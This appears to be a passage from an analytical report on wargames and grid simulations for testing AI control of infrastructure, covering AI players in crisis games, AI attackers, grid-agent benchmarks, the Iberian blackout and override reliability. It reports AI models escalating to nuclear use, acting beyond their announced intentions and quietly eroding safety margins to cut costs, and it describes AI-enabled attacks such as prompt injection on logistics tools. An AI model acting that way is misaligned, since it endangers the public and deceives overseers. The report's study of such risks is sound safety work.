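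A blue team of 350 people played the United States of 2007. A red team of 90, under the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper, played an unnamed adversary widely understood to be Iraq or Iran. The umpires, called the "white cell", judged the effects of moves. They also had to make sure that the exercise tested every concept within the time and resources available, which soon interfered with their judging.

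Blue opened with an ultimatum that ended with a demand for surrender. Van Riper expected an attack and struck first, with missiles launched from land, aircraft and commercial ships, and with speedboats full of explosives. Within about ten minutes he had sunk 19 ships, including an aircraft carrier. General Buck Kernan, the head of the command, told the white cell to refloat them.

He had practical reasons. Real paratroopers and marines were waiting to rehearse a landing, and their units had interrupted normal training and were available for only 36 hours. Congress had ordered the experiment, and the landing was a central part of it. The organisers also saw the event as one step in a longer programme. According to the *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, they had been developing these concepts since 1999 and wanted to assess them with real operational headquarters. If the game had ended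 when the fleet sank, much of the planned testing would not have happened. Kernan also told Van Riper that a real enemy would never have done what he did.

After refloating the ships, the white cell also forbade the red team to fire on blue's transport aircraft, ordered it to place its air defences in the open, where blue could easily destroy them, and barred it from using its chemical weapons. Van Riper gave up command after six days and later called the exercise a sham. Senior officers denied that anyone had rigged it and said it had validated all 11 major concepts. But in its own final report, as Zenko quotes it, the command conceded that the umpires had constrained the red team until the end state was scripted, which ensured a blue victory.

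Zenko thinks that the popular version of the story relies too much on Van Riper, who had arrived with firm objections to the concepts under test. In Zenko's view, the demands of Congress, confusion about the aims and shifting lines of authority made the trouble inevitable. He also credits the game with benefits. The blue commander, B. B. Bell, called the attack a disaster "from which we all learned a great lesson" and later set up at least 20 red teams of his own. The National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024) summarises an article in which Nate Jones argues that the findings foreshadowed the difficulties the United States met in Iraq.

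Refloating the fleet was defensible as a way to restart the exercise. Blue had learned from its defeat and repelled the next attacks, and the organisers still had a landing to rehearse. The claim that the exercise validated the concepts is much harder to defend, because the umpires had stopped the red team from contesting them. An infrastructure game could face the same problem. If a utility has booked a control-room crew to practise recovery on the second day, and the players black out the control room on the first, the organisers will want to restore power. They can do so, as long as the after-action report lists the blackout among the game's results.

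Members of the red team also kept secrets from each other, which the organisers had not scripted. In the declassified memo *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge* (2002), a red commander recalls hiding his plans from the ambassador who played his own government, and discovering afterwards that the ambassador had hidden his intentions too. A utility and its AI supplier might be just as guarded with each other in a crisis, and a game that gives them separate roles and information could reveal this.

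### Autonomous machines in human hands

In Millennium Challenge, people gave the orders on both sides. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens in a military crisis when machines make some of the decisions. In its wargame, players commanded crewed, unmanned and autonomous systems, and could choose how much autonomy a system had.

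Players changed these settings to show the other side their resolve and commitment. Crewed systems seemed to deter better than uncrewed ones, presumably because attacking them would kill people. The speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. Wong and colleagues add that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate.

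The game shows how players expect machines to behave. No autonomous weapon took part, so people's assumptions determined how quickly the machines in the game reacted and how badly they misread signals. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, had to quantify such assumptions to add autonomous combat vehicles to a commercial tabletop game. They rewrote its rules and its engagement statistics, which determine the outcome of a fight. If a designer gives the autonomous vehicle a quicker shot, it will win more duels, but that result mostly reflects the designer's assumption about its speed.

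Players' expectations may also influence the result. Many defence analysts fear that fast machines could start a "flash war", according to *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. A player who has read about flash wars is more likely to act one out.

A similar game about a power grid would provide good evidence about human decisions, because people make those decisions in the game, but hardly any about how the AI would behave. If the players can set an AI to advise, to act within limits or to act independently, the organisers can watch when the players withdraw its authority and who objects. How the AI responds within half a second of a fault depends on the particular software, so the organisers can find that out only by testing it.

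### Intelligence Rising

Organisers rarely repeat a wargame often enough to see patterns. Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to build advanced AI, is an exception. Its designers have run it for AI companies, universities, think tanks and others. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours. They call the game a tabletop exercise, but it works as a wargame because the teams compete and each turn changes the next.

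Four teams usually play two states, such as the United States and China, and two technology companies. In each turn a team chooses up to two policy actions, described in its own words, a limit that forces leaders to ration their attention. It also divides its research effort between two lines of AI development, and may keep either choice secret. All teams commit before they see the others' choices. The facilitator then resolves everything at once, using scores for each team's budget and its "soft", "hard" and "cyber" power.

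The facilitators repeatedly saw the same developments. Companies stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Governments made policy slowly and mostly in reaction to events. Teams usually split into national blocs, and the side losing the race often turned to military action to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Theft of AI models or of the secrets behind them was among the most common events in all games. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation between rivals, who found it hard to trust each other even after signing an agreement.

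Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in this evidence. The three facilitators designed the game, adjudicated it and wrote the paper, and they acknowledge that they push the story in particular directions, both explicitly and implicitly. They also exchanged lessons between games, so their impressions are not independent. They filled in a documentation form for only 17 of the 43 games and otherwise relied mainly on memory and on reports to clients. Most players came from circles already interested in AI risk, and all five games held at conferences took place at effective altruism events, where that interest is especially strong.

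The facilitators also differed slightly in how they decided whether an advanced AI system was safe. Few rulings matter more, because this one determines whether the team that rushed ahead has won or caused a catastrophe. Since the facilitators make this ruling, the 43 games can't show how dangerous AI is, but they do give a fairly good picture of how informed people compete when they believe it is powerful and dangerous. An infrastructure game has the same weakness if an umpire decides whether an AI obeys the order to stop.

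### Language models as players

Human players are expensive, busy and hard to compare with one another. According to War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, wargames typically have few runs and many uncontrolled variables, from the players' backgrounds to their mood on the day, and they give players a strong bias towards action. Replacing human players with computers is an old idea. *The Role of Automated War Gaming in Strategic Analysis* (Bennett and Davis, 1984) describes a RAND system in which a computer could play any or all of the sides, partly by using expert systems, which are programs that follow rules written by specialists. Large language models have made this far easier, because they can read a scenario and answer in prose.

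*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026) summarizes two early studies, both from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al. 2024) compared language models with national security experts (107 in one version of the study) in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts played advisers to the president and made two moves, the first of which included rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, reacted strongly to how the scenario was worded and could not portray meaningfully different opponents.

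#### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair played six games and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next action and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident, and only the affected side knew this.

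The table gives each model's wins against the other two, and the share of all its games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games with tactical nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, even when it was losing. The mildest action any of them took was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. GPT-5.2 played passively in open-ended games but very aggressively when the scenario set a time limit. Claude Sonnet 4's actions matched its announced intentions at low stakes but went beyond them once the crisis turned nuclear.

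The change under deadlines rests on four to eight games per cell, so a single game shifts a model's win rate by 12 to 25 percentage points. The deadlines also came with particular scenarios, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate their effects. Adjudication also affected the results. In two games, GPT-5.2 chose something less than all-out nuclear war, but the accident rule escalated its choice to that level. Only Gemini 3 Flash chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

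Payne considers such simulations a powerful tool, but only if analysts calibrate them against what they know of human reasoning. His comparison with an earlier study shows why. In that study, he and a colleague had language models play the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a repeated game in which two players choose to cooperate with or exploit each other. Gemini models were ruthless and OpenAI's were cooperative. Payne sees striking parallels in the nuclear games, although those used a newer generation of models. If a model's tendencies carry over from one game to another, they probably carry over from one role to another too. An organiser's choice of supplier for the opposing side may therefore also determine how ruthless or cooperative that side is.

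#### Red Kraken

On 21 July 2026, CSIS ran a wargame in which a bipartisan group of House members from two committees played Washington against an AI agent playing Beijing. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. CSIS's *Red Kraken*, which shares the agent's name, describes a crisis over Taiwan in summer 2027 in which China attacks ports, railways and other transport in the United States to slow the movement of American forces.

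Each side distributed a limited number of tokens over ten targets. Five were traditional: ports, maritime awareness, freight rail, airports and roads. The other five concerned the use of AI and data in transport, such as sensor manipulation and prompt injection. A side won a target in a given move if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent. Over three moves, the Americans spread their defences widely. Red Kraken first concentrated on West Coast ports, which it disrupted for about three to five days. It then added logistics software and IT suppliers, and finally targeted the data and workflows that AI-enabled logistics tools use to schedule cargo.

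CSIS concludes that an adaptive agent finds whatever the defenders have left open, and that the game demonstrated how well such an agent can mimic Beijing. The scoring rule explains much of the agent's success in finding gaps. Game theorists call this type of contest a Colonel Blotto game, and the player who moves second has a large advantage. Suppose both sides have 20 tokens and the defender puts two on each of ten targets. The attacker then needs five tokens to win a target, so an attacker who can see the defender's allocation can take four of the ten. Any competent opponent would concentrate its forces this way, even if it had never studied Chinese doctrine.

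The claim about mimicking Beijing has less support. CSIS points to precedents for the agent's moves, such as Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that gained lasting access to American communications, energy, transport and water systems. But an agent trained on documented Chinese operations will produce moves that resemble them. A better test would have compared the agent's moves with an operation it had never seen, or with the moves of Chinese specialists playing the same side under the same rules.

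The third move is the most relevant to AI-run infrastructure. The attack came from outside, but it caused legitimate software to give bad instructions, so keeping intruders out would no longer have been enough. CSIS wants federal contracts to require constrained permissions for AI agents, tested ways to return to an earlier version of a model, and manual procedures. These are sensible precautions, though the game didn't test whether they work. The session did present them to legislators. According to a committee statement carried by EIN Presswire, reporters had to leave the room so that members and staff could speak candidly.

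#### An artificial Russia

George Mason University's National Security Institute asked outsiders to judge its AI opponent. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 game in which 15 defence attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries played against ChatGPT 4.0, which took the role of Russia. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform under naval escort anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. In each of the five turns, the participants had 30 minutes to agree on a response by majority.

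The institute used the model off the shelf, with a long prompt that gave weights to Russian priorities and institutions and subtracted points for the risk of escalation. A gamemaster checked the model's moves for obvious errors but didn't rewrite them. Afterwards the attachés and four Russia specialists assessed how plausible the moves were.

The reviewers found the AI coherent and often awkward to deal with. When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI blocked the approach with armed coast guard vessels, protested at the United Nations, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and staged media footage. These moves split the attachés over whether to press on. But the reviewers thought the AI lacked the volatility, personal threats and brinkmanship they associate with the Kremlin. The AI also made factual mistakes. It offered Poland better terms for Russian liquefied gas that Poland doesn't buy,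 and it based a "safety zone" on a maritime treaty that, as the Latvian attaché pointed out, doesn't provide for one.

This artificial Russia never made a nuclear threat, whereas at least one side sent nuclear signals in every one of Payne's games. The models, the scenarios and the available moves all differed, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the difference. But Wolfe plausibly suggests that her Russia was cautious because the prompt penalised escalation. Officials might reach opposite conclusions about whether AI opponents are too restrained, depending on whether they read only about the Arctic game or only about Payne's games.

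### What repetition buys

The main argument for AI players is lower cost. According to CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, games would become cheaper and shorter, so designers could play several and collect more data instead of relying on one expensive event. More runs reduce the influence of chance. Suppose a language model playing a hostile state attacks the power grid in 60% of games. After 15 games, the observed share could easily be off by 25 percentage points in either direction, but after 1,500 games the margin is about 2.5 points.

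The remaining figure, however, describes the model's behaviour. If the real state would attack in only 20% of such crises, the estimate is wrong by 40 percentage points, and further runs make it look more certain without making it more accurate. *Might Wargaming be Another Instance* objects on principle to replacing the people in a wargame meant to assess or improve human decisions, though it accepts that AI can help to design and analyse the game. Wolfe is more hopeful about AI opponents but still calls validating their behaviour inherently difficult.

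Even if both arguments are right, AI players are still useful. An organiser can run a game a hundred times with them to find a broken scoring rule before the human players arrive. Like the players in a tabletop exercise, an AI attacker can also identify possible gaps for a utility to check, such as an unprotected software supplier. Comparing the results of different games is safer than using them to make forecasts. If the same model does much less damage once the defenders have manual procedures, that is a reason to study those procedures more closely, although a different attacker might respond differently.

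The objection is much weaker when the language model plays an AI. A utility that plans to let a particular model operate part of its network can put that model in charge of a simulated one, with a human team playing the dispatchers who try to stop it. The model's behavior is then what the utility needs to learn about. The result is valid only if the model is the same version, with the same instructions, tools and permissions, as the one in the control room, and the simulated network responds to its commands roughly as the real one would.

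## Computer simulation of infrastructure under automated control

Before engineers test an AI on a simulated grid, they have to choose which failures to include, because the AI will encounter only those. Past blackouts are an obvious source, but they include no mistakes by an AI dispatcher, so engineers also need a way to find failures that haven't happened yet.

### Choosing which failures to simulate

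System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas set out in 2018, is one such method. Researchers have recently started to apply it to the most advanced AI systems, according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026). Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, such as a blackout, and the hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses. They then draw the system as a loop. If an AI dispatches electricity, the AI is the controller, and it sends commands to power stations, batteries and switches. Measurements of power flow and voltage come back as feedback. The AI uses them to form its process model, an internal picture of the grid that may be wrong.

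Next, the analysts check each command for ways it could be unsafe. A command can be missing, wrong, badly timed, or applied for too short or too long a time. The table applies these four types of problem to a hypothetical city that imports most of its electricity but also has a power station and a large battery.

| Kind of unsafe command | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing | Demand rises in the evening, and the AI does not start the local power station. |
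| Wrong | The AI tells the station to reduce its output while the import lines are close to their limits. |
| Badly timed | The AI starts the station only after an import line has failed. |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The AI uses the battery to relieve a line and stops before the line has cooled, or carries on until the battery is empty. |

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) defines an unsafe control action as one that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. Context matters because an order to reduce local generation may be harmless at 3 a.m. but dangerous at 7 p.m.

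The analysts turn the table into simulations by varying each entry. They might delay the start of the power station by one, five and fifteen minutes and repeat each delay at several levels of demand. Testing 20 commands with four kinds of error in 50 states of the grid takes 4,000 runs, which a computer can manage. A large share of the runs should test errors of timing and duration, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) identifies as potentially the hardest to overcome, because an AI can act much faster than the people who supervise it.

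The analysts also work out why the AI might send an unsafe command. For example, a repair crew may have taken a line out of service without anyone updating the AI's data, so the AI plans as if the line were still available. A loss such as a blackout can also occur when every component in the loop works properly, if nobody designed the system for the conditions at the time.

Finally, they convert each hazard into a constraint. If the hazard is an AI with more freedom of action than its safeguards can cover, the constraint is that the utility must detect the mismatch and either improve the safeguards or restrict the AI. A utility could apply this constraint whenever its supplier delivers a more capable version of the software.

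STPA gives no probabilities, and its list of hazards depends on what the analysts know. A team that thinks only about overloaded lines will leave other failures out of its simulations.

### How a cascade spreads in a model

To find out whether an unsafe command blacks out the city, the analysts need a model of how the grid responds. The basic cascade algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute the flow on every line from supply and demand.
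2. Remove every line whose flow exceeds its limit.
3. Recompute the flows on the lines that remain.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no line exceeds its limit, then add up the demand that has lost its supply.

Suppose three equal lines feed the city. Each can carry 100 MW and is carrying 80 MW, for a total of 240 MW. If one line fails, the other two must carry 120 MW each. This exceeds their limits, so the program removes both, and the city loses all 240 MW of its imports.

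At a total of 200 MW, the two remaining lines would have carried 100 MW each, exactly their limit, and the city would have kept its supply. At 202 MW they would have carried 101 MW each, and the city would have lost all its supply. Because a 1% increase can turn no loss into a complete one, knowing this threshold is more useful than knowing the average loss over many runs.

The edge is so sharp partly because the program removes a line the moment it exceeds its limit. A real line heats up over minutes, so a dispatcher may have time to cut demand to 200 MW. Real lines also share power unequally, depending on each line's impedance, or opposition to alternating current, so the program has to solve equations for the whole network. A common shortcut, the direct-current (DC) approximation, holds the voltage constant everywhere. A full alternating-current (AC) calculation also works out the voltages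 but takes longer.

Some real blackouts follow this pattern. On 28 September 2003, a power line from Switzerland towards Italy arced to a tree and automatically disconnected. Its current moved to parallel lines and overloaded them, and about 56 million people lost power.

### The N-1 rule and a controller that saves money

Grid operators try to prevent such cascades with the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any one component. If *n* equal lines, each with capacity *C*, together carry a load *T*, the loss of one leaves *T*/(*n* − 1) on each of the others. This must not exceed *C*, so *T* can be at most (*n* − 1)*C*. In the three-line example, with 100 MW of capacity per line, the limit is 200 MW in total, or about 67 MW per line, which leaves a third of the capacity unused.

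An AI that minimises costs may use this spare third of the lines' capacity. Suppose the city needs 240 MW, imports 200 MW and generates the other 40 MW at a local station, which costs €30 per megawatt-hour more than importing. The AI's instructions cover costs and overloaded lines but not the N-1 rule, so it switches off the station and imports everything, saving €1,200 an hour. No alarm sounds, because each line carries only 80 MW, well below its limit.

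If one of the three lines fails every two years on average, the chance of a month without a failure is about 96%. A one-month trial of the AI would therefore very probably show lower costs and no harm. A simulation can reveal the problem in seconds by removing each line in turn, and an independent program could run the same check on every command before it reaches the equipment.

This check takes much more computation when it covers the failure of more than one component at once. A grid with 1,000 components has 1,000 possible single losses but 499,500 possible pairs. The rule is also poorly suited to a grid controlled by AI. If the AI sends the same wrong order to ten power stations, the grid loses ten components at once and may fail even if it satisfies N-1.

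### Learning to Run a Power Network

The French grid operator RTE and its partners have run a series of competitions, called Learning to Run a Power Network, to test whether AI agents can run a simulated grid while lines fail. The agents typically use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021), the organisers' review of the 2020 competition, credits this approach with finding flexibility in the grid that humans cannot. But the organisers want AI to assist human operators rather than run the grid autonomously, and they designed the next competition accordingly.

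*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes this edition, which attracted 100 participants. The agents ran about a third of a standard test grid with 118 buses, the points where lines, power stations and customers connect. Each of the 24 scenarios covered a simulated week in 2,016 five-minute steps. At every step, the agent received the complete state of the grid and could test an action in the simulator before committing to it. The simulator then used a full AC calculation to work out the next state.

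An agent could disconnect or reconnect lines and rearrange the connections inside a substation, which was cheap, or change the output of power stations, which was costly. It had more than 70,000 switching actions to choose from but could make changes at only one substation per step. An overloaded line disconnected automatically after about 15 minutes. A simulated opponent also disconnected lines at times the agents could not predict. The scenario ended as soon as any customers lost power.

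The new feature was an alarm that an agent could send to a human operator when it had low confidence in its plan, indicating which of three regions was in trouble. Each alarm used one point from an "attention budget", which held at most three points and regained 1.5 points a day. An agent could therefore raise one alarm every 16 hours on average.

Under the alarm score, an agent that got through the week received 100 points, and one that failed without a valid warning lost 200. A warning counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the failure. It earned the full 100 points at 35 minutes, falling to zero at either limit. Naming the wrong region reduced the points by a third. For example, a warning 20 minutes ahead in the right region earned 40 points. The alarm score made up 30% of the total score, and the cost of running the grid made up the rest.

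Marot and colleagues report that the winning agents became better at running the grid from one competition to the next, even when lines failed. The alarms are of more lasting interest than the agents' methods, which are now at least five years old. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of these methods, describes an agent that raised the alarm when it could not clear an overload, while the second-place team combined fixed rules with a neural network. An alarm raised only after a line overloads may come late. If customers lose power as soon as the overloaded line disconnects, the operator has about 15 minutes' warning, which would earn 20 points out of 100.

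The competition tested whether an agent can recognise the limits of its own ability, which is useful to know before a utility gives the agent any authority. The operator was represented only as a budget and no human received these alarms, so the competition did not show whether a person can use the 35 minutes.

### Language models on simulated grids

Language models usually haven't been trained on a particular grid, so they rely on general knowledge and on tools, such as a program that computes power flows. Tests published in 2025 and 2026 have very different results, partly because the tasks differ.

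*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) gives the clearest failure rates, for an agent that had to repair grids violating their operating limits. The agent succeeded in 61.5% of cases on a grid with 14 buses, 46.2% with 30 buses and 23.1% with 57 buses. On the largest grid, 162 of 321 violations remained. The agent averaged 13 tool calls on the smallest grid and 42.5 on the largest, and on larger networks it ran out of permitted steps. The percentages match 8, 6 and 3 successes in 13 cases, so the test may have been small. But the decline is a bad sign for real grids, which have far more than 57 buses.

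The test guarded well against flattering results because a separate program checked the grid the agent had produced and counted an incomplete repair as incomplete, whatever the agent claimed. The same work shows that an agent is not to blame for every shortfall. When another agent scheduled electric car charging, even the mathematically best schedule left 27.82 kilowatt-hours undelivered on the busiest days, because the site could draw only 50 kilowatts.

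Results also depend heavily on the choice of language model. *Grid-Agent* (2025) compared six models within one framework. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved every case on every network. GPT-4.1 nano had a low success rate, but when it succeeded, it often found clever solutions with very few switching operations. The developers tested their own system, so the perfect score needs independent confirmation. Still, the gap between models is a reason for a utility to repeat its tests whenever a supplier changes the model.

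*RestoreBench* (2026) tested AI models on 46 snapshots of a 118-bus grid for which the power-flow calculation found no solution. The models had to correct each case until the calculation found one. Plain chatbots generally did worst. Teams of agents cost much more than a single agent without doing consistently better.

Real dispatchers often have incomplete information, and *FLARE* (2026) comes closest to reproducing this. Language models had to restore supply on a damaged feeder, a line that carries power from a substation to customers, using degraded observations. The study counted restored customers and unsafe proposals, and measured regret, which is how much worse a decision turned out than the best available one. Some of the worst results came from runs in which the model did almost nothing, a failure classed as a missing command in STPA. Such a model would have scored well on a test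 that counted only unsafe proposals.

Changes in the grid's layout, load or share of local generation had no consistent effect on regret, though the researchers caution that this does not prove the models robust to other changes. Removing the memory of earlier steps raised the smallest model's average regret by 0.514 but hardly affected the other four. All five models are small, with 3 to 24 billion parameters. The strongest models of late 2026 might do much better, which is a reason to test them, since a good score in mathematics or programming does not establish that a model can run a feeder.

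High scores are more common among agents that analyse the grid without operating it. *PFAgent* (2026) reports a perfect result over 492 exchanges, after the developers corrected the errors made by an earlier version. In *PowerDAG* (2026), the pass rate on 150 queries about local distribution grids ranged from under 20% to 98%, depending on the language model. An engineer may notice a wrong analysis before acting on it, so these scores are weak evidence about an agent that sends commands itself.

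### The Iberian blackout

None of these tests checks whether the simulated grid behaves like a real one. Researchers can check the models against the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, because investigators have documented it in unusual detail. They do not name AI among its causes. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, whose conclusions appear in its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026). The panel calls the blackout the first in Europe caused by overvoltage.

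Reactive power flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work. A surplus, which lightly loaded lines tend to produce, raises the voltage. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage.

In the half hour before the blackout, power on the European grid oscillated twice. Spanish and French operators responded by switching on more lines and reducing the flow between their countries. This stopped the oscillations but raised the voltage, which stayed within the permitted range. At 12:32, large wind and solar plants in Spain began to reduce their output. They were operating at a fixed power factor, so the reactive power they absorbed rose and fell with their output, whatever the voltage. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, calculate that a 500 MW drop in output reduced absorption by about 100 megavars, so the voltage rose further.

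| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW. |
| 12:32:57 | Protection disconnects 355 MW near Granada. |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz. |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnects in five provinces. |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal lose synchronism with the rest of Europe. |
| 12:33:21 | All AC lines to France and Morocco are out. |
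| 12:33:24 | The DC link to France stops carrying power. |

The plants near Granada had been absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power. When they disconnected, the loss of that absorption raised the voltage at other plants, and relays disconnected those too. Each disconnection made the next more likely. Automatic load shedding worked as designed but couldn't help, because it responds to a shortage of power and the problem was high voltage.

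#### What a line-overload model would have shown

A model based only on line overload could not have shown this cascade. It has no rule for disconnecting a generator because of high voltage, and with the DC approximation the voltage can't rise. An analyst could have entered the lost generators by hand and computed the new flows, but that would not have explained why the generators were lost.

A model that treats overload as the only danger would have counted the operators' actions before the blackout as improvements, because switching on lines and reducing exports left each line with less power to carry. But ENTSO-E lists lower line loading among the factors that drove the voltage up. An AI trained on this kind of model could learn to create the conditions for such a blackout, because it would be rewarded for doing so.

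A full AC calculation would not have been enough either. Albustami and Taha note that the panel's static models, which compute voltages but not how they change from moment to moment, reproduced only 3–4 kilovolts of the 16–17 kilovolt rise at Granada. The 2021 competition also used AC calculations, but in five-minute steps, and the whole sequence in the table fits inside one step.

The voltage on the main grid was also the wrong one to monitor, because the Granada transformer's protective device responded to a higher relative voltage on the other side of the transformer. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) gives the transmission-side voltage when the transformer tripped as 417.9 kilovolts, which is below even the 420 kilovolts that European rules normally allow.

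Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that all the operators' calculations had shown the grid to be N-1 secure that morning. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish operator, said that the combined events far exceeded what the N-1 rule covers, and blamed generators that disconnected wrongly or failed to control voltage. It had an interest in this explanation, and the expert panel also listed equipment that Red Eléctrica switched by hand among the causes. But Red Eléctrica is right about the rule, which covers one loss at a time, because at Granada the first loss helped to cause the next.

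#### Running the blackout again

Albustami and Taha then built a model that included the missing parts. They placed 26 renewable plants with their relays on a test grid of 2,000 buses and reduced the plants' output as had happened on 28 April. The simulated region separated from the rest of the grid 4.1 seconds after the first plant disconnected, and then collapsed. In reality, about five seconds passed between the first loss at Badajoz and the opening of the lines to France.

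They could also change one thing at a time, which nobody can do with a real blackout:

| Change to the model | Plants that disconnected before separation | Separation from the rest of the grid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | After 19.2 seconds |
| No reduction in output | 0 | None |
| Plants adjust reactive power to the voltage | 0 | None |
| Plants keep absorbing reactive power after they trip | 6 | After 55.1 seconds |
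| No overvoltage relays at the plants | 0 | After 84.2 seconds, but the region survives |

These runs support the panel's recommendation that plants control voltage actively. They are weaker evidence for removing relays, because the model doesn't count the equipment that high voltage would have damaged.

Albustami and Taha also had to adjust the model to bring it closer to the real event. They added a large surplus of reactive power, weakened the region's connection to the rest of the grid by a factor of 15 and set the most exposed plant just below its trip threshold. Even so, the first plant to trip in the simulation was near Seville, after 15 seconds, whereas in reality it was at Granada, after 57 seconds. They had the investigators' findings to guide them, but someone building this model in March 2025 would have had to suspect that voltage was the problem.

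The main purpose was to build a faster check that operators could run beforehand. On four standard test grids, the check flagged all 55 dangerous events among 185 and gave five false alarms. So far, it has been compared only with other simulations, not measurements from a real grid.

### What else the models leave out

A model of relays can only be as accurate as its information about their settings. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains that in Spain some overvoltage thresholds were below the legal minimum and some relays disconnected plants without delay. Digital Substation counts at least ten disconnections that broke the requirements. If an analyst had assumed that every plant followed the rules, some of these plants would have stayed connected in the model.

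Small errors in the settings matter too. When Albustami and Taha allowed for an error of 1% of the normal voltage in the relay thresholds, their check could no longer guarantee that any event was safe on two of the test grids, and could guarantee only one on a third. Better data may be hard to get. According to Gouverneur, the expert panel had significant difficulty getting good data from several Spanish companies even after the blackout. Grid operators could not see most solar installations below one megawatt.

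Simulations of line failures usually assume that software works perfectly. In February 2025, a malfunction in electronic and software protection systems disconnected a high-voltage line in Chile, and the resulting blackout affected more than 90% of the population. AI agents add their own software faults. *PowerDAG* identifies silent tool failures as a weakness of earlier agents. In these failures, a tool doesn't do its job because an earlier step is missing, but it returns no error, so the agent carries on. On a real grid, an agent could rely on a switching operation that never happened. A simulator in which every command succeeds can't reveal this problem, so testers have to make some commands fail without returning an error.

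Operators' actions rarely appear in cascade models either, although they shaped the state of the Spanish grid before it collapsed. Operators had earlier disconnected some of the shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, because voltage was low during the oscillations. At 12:32, only about 58% of reactor capacity was in use, and switching on the rest by hand took longer than the time left before the collapse. This is also an argument for automation, and the expert panel recommends automatic control of reactors. A simple automatic switch may be enough, while an agent that makes dozens of tool calls before it acts could easily be too slow.

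Finally, the power grid depends on services that themselves need electricity. Power Magazine reports that voice communication failures at distribution companies and power stations slowed the restoration. The panel therefore recommends at least 24 hours of backup communications that don't rely on public networks. A city's reservoirs may last for hours after its pumps stop, so a simulation that ends with the blackout after 90 seconds doesn't include a water shortage. To include one, analysts would have to connect a grid model that works in fractions of a second to models of telephone batteries and reservoirs that cover days. They would also have to model how failures in these services delay the return of power, because crews without working phones need longer to restore it.

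## Measuring what an override is worth

Before the Iberian blackout, Spanish operators had equipment that could have lowered the voltage, but the grid collapsed before they could switch it on by hand. An override on an AI controller can also come too late, even if it passes every test, so its value depends on everything that has to happen between the first wrong command and the return to normal service.

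### From fault to fallback

Suppose an AI dispatcher orders a power station to cut its output on a cold evening when the city needs all of it. An override prevents the damage only if six things happen:

1. Someone notices that something is wrong.
2. They judge that the AI is the cause, rather than a bad meter or a broken line.
3. They have the authority to overrule it, or can quickly reach someone who does.
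4. The mechanism works, so that the AI's commands really stop.
5. All of this happens before the lines overload.
6. Staff or simpler equipment keep the city supplied once the AI is off.

If each of the six steps succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the sequence succeeds only 53% of the time. A law that requires human oversight can settle the third step, and the shutdown switches that players wanted in Robot Insurgency would help with the fourth, but neither helps a dispatcher who hasn't noticed the fault.

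### A formula for the yearly value

A utility can combine most of these steps in a formula for the yearly value *V* of an override:

*V* = *λ* · *L* · *d* · *m* · *p* − *f* · *c* − *k*

The first term is the loss that the override prevents, and the other two are its costs. The values in the table are illustrative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value | Where a utility could get a figure |
|---|---|---|---|
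| *λ* | Failures a year | 0.2 | Incident records, if there are enough incidents |
| *L* | Loss per failure | $50 million | Computer simulation |
| *d* | Chance that staff detect the failure and judge it correctly | 0.9 | Simulator studies |
| *m* | Chance that the mechanism works | 0.95 | Tests on the real equipment |
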